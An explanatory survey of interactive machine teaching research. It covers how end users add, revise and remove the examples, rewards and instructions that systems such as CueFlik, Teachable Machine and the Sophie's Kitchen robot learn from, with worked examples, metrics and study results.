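# Interactive machine teaching by end users: what happens when people edit, review and remove the examples, demonstrations and instructions a system learns from

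## What it means to add, review, edit and remove what a system was taught

Interactive machine teaching is a way of building software in which a person (the teacher) shapes the behavior of a program (the learner) by giving it examples, demonstrations, corrections or instructions, watching what changes, and then adding more or removing some. The teacher usually knows the subject well and has no training in machine learning. A typical teacher would be a paralegal who has to sort tens of thousands of documents by a concept that matters in only one case. Ramos, Meek and colleagues argue in *Interactive machine teaching* that the approach lets such people build models because it draws on teaching abilities they already have, and that the resulting models are easier to debug.

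The process is a loop in which the teacher supplies something, the learner updates, and the teacher inspects the result and decides what to change. *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning* (Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos, 2019) gives a small example, a classifier (a model that sorts items into classes) for sports news. The teacher searches a set of articles for the name "Lionel Messi" and labels each result as sports or not sports. The system trains a model on those labels, and the teacher compares its predictions with them. Where they disagree, the teacher writes a feature, a property of the input that the model can use to reach its output. In this example, the feature is whether the article contains the word "soccer". After the system retrains, its predictions match the labels.

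Every move in that example adds something. A teacher can also review the lessons so far, or what the learner made of them, before deciding whether to change anything. Revision means changing a lesson by editing it, undoing a step or going back to an earlier state. Retraction means withdrawing a lesson so that it no longer affects behavior. It is often hard to tell from the outside whether a retraction has succeeded, because an example can still affect behavior after it is deleted.

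### Where the idea came from

The oldest strand involved no statistical learning. *Programming by Example* (Halbert, 1984) describes a system that records a user's actions as they perform a task once in the ordinary interface, and can then run them again. Halbert built it into SmallStar, a working simulation of an early office computer, the Xerox Star. Users could open the recorded program and a sheet describing the data it acted on, as Halbert shows in *SmallStar*, and they changed what they had taught the system by editing the program. SmallStar made no guesses about what the user meant to generalize, which avoided wrong guesses but required the user to spell out any generalization by hand.

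Fails and Olsen (2003) brought the name "interactive machine learning" to the study of user interfaces in *Interactive Machine Learning*. Their tool, Crayons, let interface designers train a classifier for camera images by painting on them. In an example from the paper, reproduced in Knox's course slides *Interactive Machine Learning*, the user dabs a little paint on a hand and a little on the background. The first classifier labels too much of the hand as background, so the user paints more skin where it failed. The second finds most of the hand but also labels some background as hand, which a third round of painting corrects. With 77,000 pixels per image, twenty images could yield over a million training examples, but in practice there were around 100,000 because people painted only the pixels they needed to correct.

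That habit of painting only the errors depends on fast retraining. *Machine Teaching by Domain Experts* (Pinhanez, 2019) cites experiments by Fails and Olsen as showing that people will wait less than about five seconds for a system to retrain. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) contrasts fast retraining with a project in which machine-learning practitioners clustered protein structures for biochemists. The practitioners showed the biochemists a clustering, heard that two proteins did not belong together or that a cluster was too small, adjusted the settings, and came back for another meeting. An interactive system updates quickly and in small steps that each change one aspect of the model, so a teacher can see which action caused which change.

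The learner also influences the teacher. Amershi and colleagues describe a professional cellist who used the Wekinator, a tool for building musical instruments that respond to gestures, to train a recognizer for her bowing. When the recognizer performed poorly, she discovered that her articulation was less precise than she had believed. Some students who used the tool changed their goals to match what the learner could do. This makes results hard to interpret, since teachers may be satisfied because the model improved or because they lowered their goals.

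Researchers at Microsoft turned the loop into a program of work that they called machine teaching. Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017), in *A New Paradigm for Building Machine Learning Systems*, set it against ordinary machine-learning research: the older field tries to improve the learner, and machine teaching tries to make the teacher more productive. They model it on programming. A programmer inspects, edits code, compiles and tests; a teacher inspects, edits or adds knowledge, trains and tests. (The same term has an unrelated use in theory, as Sultanum, Ghorashi and colleagues, in *A Teaching Language for Building Object Detection Models*, point out, where it means computing the best possible training set for a known algorithm and a known target.)

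The boundaries of the field are loose. Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop machine learning*, divide it by who is in control. In active learning the system picks the examples and asks a person for labels, in machine teaching the domain expert directs the process, and interactive machine learning lies somewhere between. Knox counts input as teaching only if the person gives it on purpose, in a teaching role. A "like" given to steer future recommendations therefore qualifies, but a click that a shop logs incidentally does not.

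Simard and colleagues also allowed for teachers changing their minds, which most of machine learning assumed they would not do. In their example, a teacher building a classifier for gardening web pages at first labels pages about botanical gardens as gardening, then decides hundreds of labels later that they are not. The paper describes relabeling them all as "a huge burden on the teacher". If the teacher had instead filed those pages under a sub-concept, "botanical gardens", one edit to the relation between the two concepts would reverse the decision, however many pages had been labeled. Ramos, Ng and colleagues (2020) call the work of finding such pieces of a concept and naming them knowledge decomposition.

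The Microsoft design goes further and keeps every label forever, on the grounds that labels always retain some meaning. That seems right when a teacher has changed the definition of a concept, but it is less convincing when the teacher clicked the wrong label and it was never true of the item. The paper also recommends version control for labels, features and learners, so that a team can return to an earlier state. At an internal Microsoft conference in 2016, one employee told a panel that her worst nightmare was a good model that nobody could reproduce after someone tweaked it.

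### Four places to keep a lesson

How a teacher changes a lesson depends on where the system stores it. *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning* (Dudley and Kristensson, 2018) distinguishes between changing the model indirectly, by relabeling or adding data, and changing it directly, by adjusting its parameters. Systems built on language models, which generate text in response to text, can also store lessons in two places outside the model's parameters.

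Training uses examples to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Each example typically shifts many of these numbers a little, and each number reflects many examples. Deleting an example from the file therefore does not change the trained model. The model has to be retrained without it, or an engineer has to approximate retraining through a procedure called machine unlearning. A simple classifier trained on a few hundred short documents can be retrained in moments. Pinhanez noted in 2019 that retraining a typical deep-learning system often took days on specialized hardware. With such a system, a teacher's deletion may have no effect until the model's owner next trains it, or the owner may never act on the deletion.

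*Editable features and weights.* Many text classifiers give each word a weight, add up the weights of the words in a document and compare the sum with a cutoff. If the interface exposes the weights, a teacher who sees that "free" counts too heavily toward spam can set its weight to zero. The system only has to recompute the sum, so the teacher sees the effect at once. But the next training run on the same messages can restore the weight unless the software holds the teacher's value fixed. Other words that tend to appear beside "free" may also still provide much of the same evidence for spam.

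A prompt is the text that a language model receives before it produces an answer. It can include a standing rule, either typed by the user or copied from an instruction file, such as the AGENTS.md file that a coding agent reads before it works. Editing the rule doesn't retrain the model. The edit takes effect when the software next loads the text and the model processes it, so an agent that loaded the file this morning may still be working from the old version. The earlier part of a long conversation can also contain the withdrawn rule, or work that followed it. Even when the text is up to date, a rule in the prompt only makes the desired behavior more likely.

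Some chatbots and agents keep an *external memory store*, a database of facts from past conversations. When a new question arrives, the software searches the database and copies matching records into the prompt. To retract a fact, the system must delete the record and everything derived from it, including any summary that absorbed it, its search index entry, cached copies, and other records the software inferred from it. If any of these remain, the fact can come back after the user has seen it disappear, as happens in practice with chatbot memories.

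The same lesson can be stored in several of these places. A user's correction might go into a chatbot's memory store today and into a training set next month. Deleting the memory would not remove the copy in the training set.

### Removing a mistake and compensating for it

A simple example shows why retraction is more than another kind of correction. Suppose each item has a score, and the learner accepts items that score above a threshold set halfway between the mean of the "yes" examples and the mean of the "no" examples. The teacher supplies "yes" examples at 8, 9 and 10 and "no" examples at 1, 2 and 3, so the means are 9 and 2 and the threshold is 5.5. The teacher then mistakenly labels another item at 9 as "no".

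| What the learner has | Mean of "yes" | Mean of "no" | Threshold | New item at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six original examples | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | accepted |
| The same, plus a mistaken "no" at 9 | 9 | 3.75 | 6.375 | rejected |
| Mistake kept, one correct "yes" at 6 added | 8.25 | 3.75 | 6.0 | exactly on the line |
| Mistake kept, five correct "yes" at 6 added | 7.125 | 3.75 | 5.4375 | accepted |
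| Mistake removed, nothing added | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | accepted |

A teacher who notices that the item at 6 is now on the wrong side can remove the mistake or add more examples. Removing the mistake restores the threshold to 5.5 in one step. Labeling the item at 6 as "yes", the correction most interfaces prompt for, lowers the threshold only to 6.0. It takes five such labels to bring it below 5.5, and the learner then accepts an item at 5.45 that the original learner would have rejected. Adding correct "no" examples at 2 gradually dilutes the mistake. Four are enough to get the item at 6 accepted, but the threshold approaches 5.5 without reaching it.

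The damage the mistake does also depends on the learner. If the rule had used medians instead of means, the stray "no" would have moved the threshold only from 5.5 to 5.75, and the item at 6 would have stayed on the correct side. A teacher who cannot see which rule the system uses will find it hard to predict what a deletion will do.

To say whether a removal helped, one needs new cases. A held-out test is a set of examples that the learner never trains on and that serves only to measure how it handles such cases. The effect of removing an example is then the held-out performance with the example minus the performance without it:

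effect = performance with the example − performance without it

The four held-out items are 2 and 4, which are truly "no", and 6 and 7, which are truly "yes". With the mislabeled example, the learner gets three of the four right, an accuracy of 0.75. Without it, the learner gets all four right, so the example's effect is 0.75 − 1.00 = −0.25. A negative effect means that removing the example improves accuracy, a positive effect means that removing it reduces accuracy, and zero means that removing it makes no measurable difference.

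An example can matter even when removing it has zero effect. Suppose the teacher had made the same mistake twice, with two "no" labels at 9. The threshold is then 6.9, and the learner still gets three of four right. Removing one of the labels lowers the threshold to 6.375, but the item at 6 is still rejected, so the measured effect is zero. The item is accepted only if both labels are removed. Someone who tested the examples one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Under this definition, an example's effect depends on all the other examples and on which cases are in the test.

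### How to tell whether a model got better

Those cases are kept apart because a learner can overfit, meaning that it fits the examples at hand so closely that it does worse on new ones. In the extreme case, a program that stored every training article with its label and answered "no" to anything else would be perfect on the training set and useless on new articles. The sports classifier above ended with predictions that matched all the labels, but this is little evidence of how well it would classify new articles.

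Simard and colleagues argue that features chosen by a teacher are immune to this problem because the teacher picks them for their meaning, independently of the training set. That independence is doubtful in practice, since the experts Wall and colleagues observed often wrote features while looking at a training document the model had got wrong. One novice in the same research said the model being built was "probably super overfit".

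A single figure for performance can mislead even on a proper test. Imagine 1,000 articles, of which 50 are about travel. A classifier flags 40 of them, and 30 of those really are about travel. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are right, is 30 out of 40, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of travel articles that it flagged, is 30 out of 50, or 0.6. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

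F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is about 0.67 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a classifier needs both good precision and good recall to get a good F1. Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 articles that the classifier sorted correctly, is 97 percent. A classifier that flagged no articles would have 95 percent accuracy and zero recall.

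Teachers in the Microsoft style often have no held-out test because they create the labels as they work. Wall and colleagues' experts described checking a model by calling up a batch of articles that it predicts as positive and counting how many are right; nine out of ten is reassuring. This check estimates precision but doesn't measure how many travel articles the model missed. All six experts called testing important, but only one did it in a 35-minute session.

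The same researchers then tested 24 novices, who watched about fifteen minutes of training videos, passed a quiz, and each spent 45 minutes teaching a travel classifier over a collection of 90,000 articles. Some received timely suggestions based on the experts' habits, such as when to look for likely errors. The median F1 was 0.24 with the suggestions and 0.22 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, compared with 0.29 for three experts. Wall and colleagues describe the novices' models as comparable to the experts'. That description is fair, but it relies on a baseline of only three experts, which they themselves call anecdotal. All the scores are also low, though the researchers had not expected good models after 45 minutes. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.24 would mean that about three in four flagged articles were wrong.

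### What people do when nobody sets the task

In *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models* (2018), Yang, Suh and colleagues studied people building models for their own purposes, rather than giving participants a problem, a tool and a measure as laboratory studies do. They interviewed 14 non-experts and 10 of the professional consultants whom some non-experts had hired, and surveyed another 98 non-experts. "Non-expert" meant someone without a degree in machine learning, statistics, mathematics or artificial intelligence. Most were trained software engineers, and only one survey respondent could not program. The group is therefore more technical than the teachers in most research on end users and, if anything, might be expected to do better.

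Almost all of the non-experts interviewed judged a model only by its percentage accuracy and considered it finished once that figure looked good enough. In several cases they put the model to use without suspecting that it might be biased or overfit. None of them mentioned overfitting or voiced any doubt that their models were valid, and they trusted the results more than their own consultants did. Their not raising these problems in an interview is weak evidence that they were unaware of them, and some had no need to worry. One developer trained a system to recognize household sounds, such as the ding of a microwave oven, and it worked only in his own home, but he didn't want to use it anywhere else.

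Most non-experts' only strategy for fixing a poor model was to add more data. They would ask a consultant whether to add examples or features, and when they had no more of either to add, they moved to a more complex model. In all the interviews and survey answers, Yang and colleagues found no non-expert who had ever removed or simplified a feature while debugging. One software engineer spent a week on features, saw no change and declared them useless.

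The consultants worked in nearly the opposite order. They began with a basic model, changed one component at a time so they would know the cause when something broke, and kept asking whether each piece of information was signal or noise. Removing information comes much more naturally to someone who asks that question than to someone who started with all the data and features and has one number to watch.

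As a remedy, Yang and colleagues proposed test-driven machine teaching, a design idea that they left others to evaluate. Before any training, the user picks a few cases that the model must get right. Non-experts tended to pick only positive cases, so the tool warns users who do this. After each round, it shows the model's answer on every case, so that users see more than an accuracy score.

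## Image classifiers taught by example: CueFlik and later studies of novices

The non-experts Yang and colleagues studied mostly responded to a disappointing model by adding data. Researchers used an image-search program called CueFlik to measure the downsides of that habit. In three experiments published between 2008 and 2010, they varied what people saw while teaching the program, and in the last one they let people remove examples.

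CueFlik is meant for searches where the user can recognize the right pictures but can't easily describe them in keywords. *CueFlik* (Fogarty, Tan and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of someone who searches the web for "mountain" and finds a movie poster and a picture of a dog among the landscapes. The user drags several scenic pictures into a panel to start a rule named "Scenic", then marks more images as matching or not matching until the order of the results looks right. CueFlik saves the rule, so the user can apply it to a later search for "water".

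### How CueFlik turns examples into a ranking

CueFlik compares images by simple visual properties: hue, saturation, brightness, edges, overall shape and texture. It computes how far apart two images are on each measure and adds the results up, giving each measure a weight:

D(i, j) = Σ wₘ × dₘ(i, j)

Here dₘ(i, j) is the distance between images i and j on measure m, and wₘ is the weight of that measure. A developer would normally set the weights by hand. CueFlik can't rely on that, because nobody knows in advance whether a user will care about color or shape, so it learns the weights from the user's examples. It looks for the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

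f(w) = Σ D(i, j) over pairs of matching examples + Σ D(i, j) over pairs of non-matching examples + ln Σ e^(−D(i, j)) over all pairs

The first two sums grow when examples with the same label lie far apart, so minimizing them pulls each group together. Alone, they could be minimized by setting every weight to zero, which is useless because it puts all images at distance zero from each other. The third term prevents this. e^(−D) is 1 for two images at distance zero and shrinks as they move apart, so the term is small only when examples are spread out. Since the first two sums penalize spreading within a group, the most effective way to lower the total is to put weight on measures that separate matching images from non-matching ones. If the matching examples are mostly yellow and have nothing else in common, and the others are not yellow, hue gets most of the weight.

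With the weights settled, CueFlik scores every image in the search results by its nearest neighbors among the examples:

score = 1 − P ÷ (P + N)

P is the distance to the nearest matching example and N the distance to the nearest non-matching example. An image at distance 1 from a match and 3 from a non-match scores 0.75. CueFlik sorts the results by this score, and a user with several rules can set how much each counts.

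Because only the nearest example of each kind matters, one wrong label can badly distort the scores of nearby images. Suppose the user accidentally labels an image 0.5 away from the one above as non-matching. If the weights stay the same, the score of the image above falls from 0.75 to 0.33. Adding a correct matching example, also 0.5 away, raises it only to 0.5, whereas removing the mistaken example brings it back to 0.75.

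CueFlik is unusual in that removing an example also removes its influence on the learned rule. The system keeps the examples themselves, and the function it minimizes to learn a rule has a single minimum, so the rule depends only on the examples currently in the set. Undoing a step therefore restores the earlier model. This is not quite true at the start, because while the user has supplied only matching examples, CueFlik picks random images from the results to stand in for non-matching ones.

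### Seeing less of the ranking

In the 2008 experiment, twelve people built rules with six versions of the interface. For each task they received a sheet showing ten target images, such as product photos from a search for "stereo", and had up to two and a half minutes to build a rule that would rank such images highly. Fogarty and colleagues held the targets out of the search results as a test set, so participants could not train on them or see where they ranked. They scored each rule by how many places, on average, it raised the hidden targets.

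Some versions of the interface showed the full ranking of about 1,000 images, and others showed only the 50 best and 50 worst matches. People who saw only the best and worst matches built better rules, from fewer examples and in less time. The evidence that their rules were better is weak, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about four times in a hundred (p ≈ 0.044). The evidence that they used fewer examples and less time is somewhat stronger.

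Fogarty and colleagues suspect that showing the complete ranking leads people to keep correcting small errors in its uncertain middle, and that these borderline labels cause CueFlik to give weight to irrelevant properties. Consistent with this explanation, some versions also displayed the images that the system was least sure about, which in theory teach it the most, but these did not improve the rules.

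The rules carried over to new searches fairly well. Across three related searches, people who kept their rule and adjusted it supplied 17.4 examples on average, compared with 24.2 for people who started over each time, with no measurable loss of quality.

Participants also invented concepts, such as "sports action shots". CueFlik cannot recognize sports, but within a search for "football" the action shots tend to look alike, perhaps because they are close-ups or show little of the field. Many such rules worked surprisingly well for this reason. Participants had difficulty when they tried to narrow a good visual rule by subject. The new examples had a subject in common but looked different, and the ranking shifted in ways the participants could not predict.

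### Models that got worse with more teaching

The version with only the extremes both reduced the number of images people saw and limited them to the ones the system was surest about. Such images closely resemble examples the user has already labeled, so labeling another one teaches the system little. In *Overview-Based Example Selection in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues therefore kept the small display but filled it with more varied images.

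Their method comes from the problem of placing a few sensors so that their readings reveal as much as possible about the places without one. CueFlik picks images one at a time, choosing the image i for which this ratio is highest:

(what the images already picked leave unexplained about i) ÷ (what the images not yet picked leave unexplained about i)

The ratio is high for an image that is unlike those already displayed and typical of those not yet shown. A second method selected images spread along the main directions in which the images varied. Both methods count as overviews in the results below.

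Twenty people each trained ten concepts, with up to four minutes per concept. The score was the average rank of the hidden targets, so a lower score was better.

| | Surest images only | Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Average target rank at the person's best point | 149 | 128 |
| Average target rank when the person stopped | 223 | 178 |
| Seconds taken to reach the best point | 120 | 108 |
| Total seconds spent teaching | 176 | 197 |

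Overviews led to better models, both at the best point and at the end, but in both columns the final model is much worse than the best one. Overviews improved the best model by 21 places, while teaching past that point worsened the model by 49 places with overviews and 74 without. With overviews, people spent nearly half of their teaching time after reaching their best model. *Designing for End-User Interactive Concept Learning in CueFlik*, a short workshop paper by Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, describes the same pattern as users continuing to supply examples that hurt the model.

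Some of this decline may come from how the researchers measured it. They defined the best point in hindsight, as the first moment when the score came within 5 percent of the person's highest score on the task. When a score fluctuates, comparing its high point with its final value will show a loss even if the extra teaching did no harm. But the losses are large for a measurement effect, and participants noticed them. One said of the system that "as I kept going it did worse".

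Participants had little basis for deciding when to stop. They could not see the targets, and Amershi and colleagues suggest that overviews made a model harder to judge because they show more of the unusual images at the edges of a concept. Adding groups of similar images to the overviews, which was meant to make them easier to interpret, led to worse final models.

### Going back, and a graph that people tried to raise

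People in the 2009 experiment could not return to an earlier model when they saw theirs getting worse. In *Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2011) trace this to an assumption in earlier research that the teacher's role is to answer the question "what class is this object?" A teacher who can revise can also ask how the model would change if the labels were different.

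In the 2010 experiment, people could remove individual examples, undo and redo their steps, or click on an earlier model in a history panel to return to it. They used these tools in 68 percent of the tasks in which they were available. One participant compared working without them to "typing on a keyboard without a backspace key". With the tools, people ended with better models in the same amount of time. *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2010) reports that the improvement was for difficult concepts.

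That gain is better evidence that over-teaching does real damage than the gap between best and final scores, because it compares final models with each other. The combined result doesn't show which of the tools produced it. Returning to an earlier model discards everything taught since, including the good examples, whereas removing one bad example keeps the later teaching. Models still declined somewhat from their best point in every version of the interface, so revision did not solve the problem of knowing when to stop.

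The history panel also contained a graph of each model's estimated accuracy. People who had the history display spent more time and took more steps, but their models were no better. They seemed to treat raising the accuracy estimate as a goal. One participant described wanting "the graph to go up" instead of concentrating on the results.

The graph used a standard estimate, leave-one-out cross-validation. The system sets aside one training example, trains on the others, checks whether it labels the missing one correctly, and repeats this for every example. This estimate can mislead here because the user chooses the examples. Suppose a model gets eight of ten right, an estimate of 80 percent. If the user adds ten near-copies of an image that the model already handles, the estimate rises to 90 percent, while the search results may hardly change. Deleting the two failures could raise it to 100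 percent, even if they were the most informative examples in the set. A user who can delete examples while watching the estimate can therefore easily raise it while making the model worse, although Amershi and colleagues do not report anyone doing so deliberately.

### Novices who take their own pictures

CueFlik users chose among images that a search engine had found, but users of later tools took the photos themselves, so the variety in the training set depended on how they held the camera. In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020) recruited 100 people through Amazon's crowdwork platform to teach a phone to tell apart three similar household objects, such as three spice jars or three cereal boxes. Each person took 30 photos of each object, tested the resulting model on 15 new photos, then trained a second model from scratch and tested it. The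 researchers asked for a recognizer that would work "anywhere, anytime, for anyone", and promised a bonus for passing a robustness test.

Twenty-three participants included no variation in their first training set. When Hong and colleagues asked what they had considered important, five of them mentioned consistency, and one wrote "Keeping the pictures the same". Thirty near-identical photos give a classifier little more information than one photo does, though such consistency may be sensible when teaching a person. Other participants believed that the model read the text on the packaging.

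Most people did vary their training photos, usually by distance or viewpoint. They varied their test photos less:

| What the person varied for at least one object | Training photos | Test photos |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the camera | 65 of 100 people | 57 |
| Viewpoint | 63 | 49 |
| Background or location | 39 | 21 |
| Lighting | 19 | 6 |

Part of the drop is probably because there were fewer test photos, since five pictures of an object allow less variation than thirty. Still, 30 people tested their model without any variation, so they could not have learned whether it would work in another room.

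The average F1 score barely changed between the first attempt (0.746) and the second (0.749). The only statistically significant change in how people took their training photos was for the worse, as fewer of them varied the background. Hong and colleagues suspect that people were trying to make the training photos resemble their test photos, which would raise the score without making the recognizer more robust.

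These scores need careful interpretation because participants tested their models on photos they had taken themselves. The 22 participants who said they would change nothing had models that averaged 0.981, but some may have had good models and others may have chosen easy test photos. The choice of objects also mattered. Among the participants with lower scores, 38 had picked spices, whose containers can look much alike. One participant worked out that a black stove behind the curry looked like the black cap on the cumin, the kind of diagnosis that a more varied test makes possible.

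The study provides little evidence about deletion because the second round replaced all the photos, so participants could not keep the good ones and discard the bad. While the server was training, they had to pick their best 10 of 30 photos, then 5 of those, then one, but Hong and colleagues had not finished analyzing these choices when they published.

### Starting over, and the origami recognizer that learned color

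Children using a webcam behaved quite differently from adults who only add examples. In *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children*, Dwivedi, Gandhi and colleagues (2021) studied 14 children aged 7 to 13 who used Google's Teachable Machine, a browser tool, to build classifiers with three classes, mostly of folded paper shapes. The tool uses a ready-made neural network to convert each image into a list of numbers, then finds the class with the most similar stored example. As in CueFlik, discarding an example removes it from the comparison.

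Every child discarded all the examples in a class and started it again at least once (the median was three times), but only four added examples to an existing class. One reason may be that a new set is easy to collect with a webcam. Two children, John and Sandy, accidentally recorded some wrong images. John added correct ones to outweigh them. Sandy watched the confidence bars but couldn't tell whether the wrong images had made any difference, so she added a few more correct ones and then discarded the whole set.

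Starting over helps only if the new examples don't repeat the old set's fault. Kevin reset his examples eight times. His images showed both a blue paper shape and his blue coat, and the predictions were based on the coat. After an adult pointed this out, he bent down out of the frame, so his new images showed more of the background, while the examples for his other classes stayed unchanged. The classifier still made mistakes, which Kevin blamed on the light.

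Most of these faults emerged when the children tested each other's classifiers. A model trained with one child's face behind the paper shape often failed with another's. The predictions of John's classifier fluctuated when his adult partner tried it, so he retrained it with stickers held so close that they covered the camera and left no background. He explained that this was easier because "with the face, you have to do it exactly". The new classifier was easier for other people to use, but it no longer recognized origami and identified only colors.

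John was also one of three children who kept training until the confidence score reached 100 percent. Filling the frame with a single color is a good way to reach that score, much as adding near-copies would raise the accuracy shown in CueFlik's graph. Dwivedi and colleagues nevertheless recommend showing children the score, because it prompted them to move objects around and guess what the classifier was using. That seems right for a lesson about machine learning, where children can learn from a classifier that mistakenly detects color, but it is a weaker argument for showing the score in a tool that someone intends to rely on. Twelve adults were present to ask questions and point things out, so the sessions show what children can notice with help.

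Novices' plans for fixing a classifier may differ from what they do in practice. In *Exploring AI Problem Formulation with Children via Teachable Machines* (2024), Dwivedi, Elsayed-Ali and colleagues asked ten children to design a teachable machine on paper. Most expected it to make errors, and their proposed fixes included adding training data, retraining and, in some cases, having the machine debug itself.

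### Checking what the model looks at

A model can identify an object correctly because of something else in the image, and its confidence score won't show this. Zhou (2022), in *Exploiting and Guiding User Interaction in Interactive Machine Teaching*, added a heat map to the camera view to highlight the parts of the image that most influence a prediction. Two models each identified a cup with about 70 percent confidence, but the heat map highlighted the cup for one model and the masked face of the person holding it for the other. The teacher had labeled whole scenes that included the face as "cup".

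Zhou then built LookHere, which lets a teacher single out the object by holding it or pointing at it. The system outlines the object and stores the outline with the image. Twelve people with no background in machine learning tried LookHere and three other ways of teaching, including plain demonstration in front of the camera and tracing each object by hand afterwards.

| Way of teaching | Average time (seconds) | Classification accuracy | Accuracy in locating the object |
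|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration only | 67 | 0.847 | 0.139 |
| Gestures (LookHere) | 104 | 0.824 | 0.605 |
| Tracing by hand | 1,483 | 0.833 | 0.732 |

The differences in classification accuracy are small compared with the variation between participants, so accuracy alone doesn't show a clear benefit from outlining the object. The last column shows that models taught by demonstration alone mostly failed to pick out the object and may therefore fail when the face or the room changes. A misplaced highlight doesn't show the teacher which images to remove, however, and Zhou leaves open how a system should help people correct a misunderstood concept other than by labeling more data.

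Heat maps and rows of thumbnails are also no use to people who can't see them. Hong and colleagues note that object recognizers taught in this way are typically intended for blind people, but their own participants were sighted. They cite an earlier study in which eight people with visual impairments trained recognizers for 15 objects. There was no second round of teaching, and blind participants had no way to review the photos they had taken. A blind user can delete a blurred or badly framed photo only if the tool describes the fault in speech or another form they can use.

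## A simulated kitchen robot taught by reward and advice

A label on a photo has a fairly clear meaning, such as "this is a cup" or "this image matches." Some systems instead learn only from grades on their actions, and the person giving a grade may mean something by it that the software was not designed to handle. Researchers at MIT studied this problem in the mid-2000s with Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which people taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake.

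Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, and can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. To bake the cake, Sophie has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. One sequence that works takes 28 actions. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt and return everything to the shelf. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal describe how players taught the task by dragging the mouse up for a positive message or down for a negative one, which sent a reward between −1 and 1. Players could also click on an object to show that the message was about that object, but they could not tell Sophie what to do.

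### What a reward does in Q-learning

Sophie learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually comes to favor the actions that lead to more reward. The game used a standard version called Q-learning. It keeps a table with a value for each action in each state, a state being one arrangement of the robot and the objects. The value estimates how much reward will follow, immediately and later, if the robot takes that action in that state. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven possible actions in each. After every action, the program updates one entry in the table:

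new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here s is the state the robot was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward that followed and s′ is the state it reached. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value of any action available in the new state. Sophie's designers set γ to 0.75, so a reward one step later counts for three-quarters as much, and α to 0.3, so each update moves the old value 30 percent of the way toward the new estimate.

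Suppose all the values are zero, and Sophie has picked up the bowl and put it back on the shelf. The player wants Sophie to pick it up again and take it to the table, so the player clicks on the bowl and sends a reward of 1. The last action was putting the bowl down, and this is the entry that changes (leaving out a small cost of 0.04 that the game charges for each step):

0 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.75 × 0 − 0) = 0.3

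The player meant to encourage picking up the bowl, but the value of that action is still zero. If Sophie happens to pick it up and the player sends nothing, the value rises to 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.0675, but only because Sophie can then put the bowl down again. If the player rewarded the bowl every time Sophie returned it to the shelf, the value of putting it down would climb toward 2.29, more than twice the largest reward a player can send. Sophie would learn to pick the bowl up and put it down indefinitely. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) calls such loops positive reward cycles and cites earlier research where they often appeared when a program treated human feedback as ordinary reward.

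### How people used the signal

Eighteen people played the game in the first study, and all but one taught Sophie the task. Some had experience with machine learning, and on average the participants rated their experience 3.7 on a seven-point scale.

Fifteen of the 18 players sent rewards to the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. Thomaz and colleagues counted these rewards as guidance about what to do next, since no useful step in the recipe ends with an empty bowl or tray on the shelf. Eight players gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had just used. In interviews, many players confirmed that they were pointing to the object they wanted Sophie to use or avoid next. The interface may have encouraged this, because clicking on an object feels like pointing, and some players said they never understood how the robot used these rewards. But players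 used the messages for guidance even though the instructions described them all as feedback.

Players also favored positive rewards, which made up 69.8 percent of a player's rewards on average. Most did so even in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people were encouraging the robot, or that they gave up on negative rewards because Sophie seemed to ignore them. A later experiment gives some support to the first explanation. MacQuarrie (2012), summarizing a 2008 article by Thomaz and Breazeal, reports that positive and negative rewards evened out when players could also reward the robot itself. Perhaps players then used those rewards for encouragement and the others to judge the robot's actions. Q-learning does not make this distinction, so it treats a reward meant as encouragement as evidence that the last action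 was good.

Players sent 0.77 rewards per action on average, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of the session, although the researchers had expected it to fall as the novelty wore off. Several players said they gave more rewards once they realized their feedback was working. This is a sensible way to treat a pupil, but Q-learning benefits more from early rewards. Players also gradually stopped attaching rewards to objects, which "did not seem to be working". They were right, because the program ignored which object they had clicked.

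### Separate advice, and a robot that takes back its last step

Thomaz's thesis on the project, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), added a separate channel for advice. Sophie paused for 1.5 seconds before each action. If the player right-clicked on an object during the pause, the program chose at random among the actions involving that object. Otherwise, it chose in the usual way. Advice affected only which action Sophie tried next, and rewards updated the table as before.

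Another change affected how Sophie responded to negative rewards. As Thomaz and Breazeal explain in an earlier article, also titled *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, a punishment in standard Q-learning has no visible effect until the robot returns to the state in which it took the punished action, which can take a very long time. In the new version, a reward below −0.25 also made Sophie reverse its last action where possible. Sophie turned back, put down what it had picked up, or picked up what it had put down. It could not undo using one object on another, such as adding eggs to the bowl.

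Thomaz tested the two changes separately, comparing each with feedback alone. Fewer than 30 people took part in the guidance test, and 97 people played online in the undo test. The figures are averages per player.

| | Feedback only | Feedback and guidance | Feedback only, online | Feedback and undo, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions during training | 816 | 368 | 256 | 224 |
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
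| Failed attempts before the first success | 18.7 | 11.0 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
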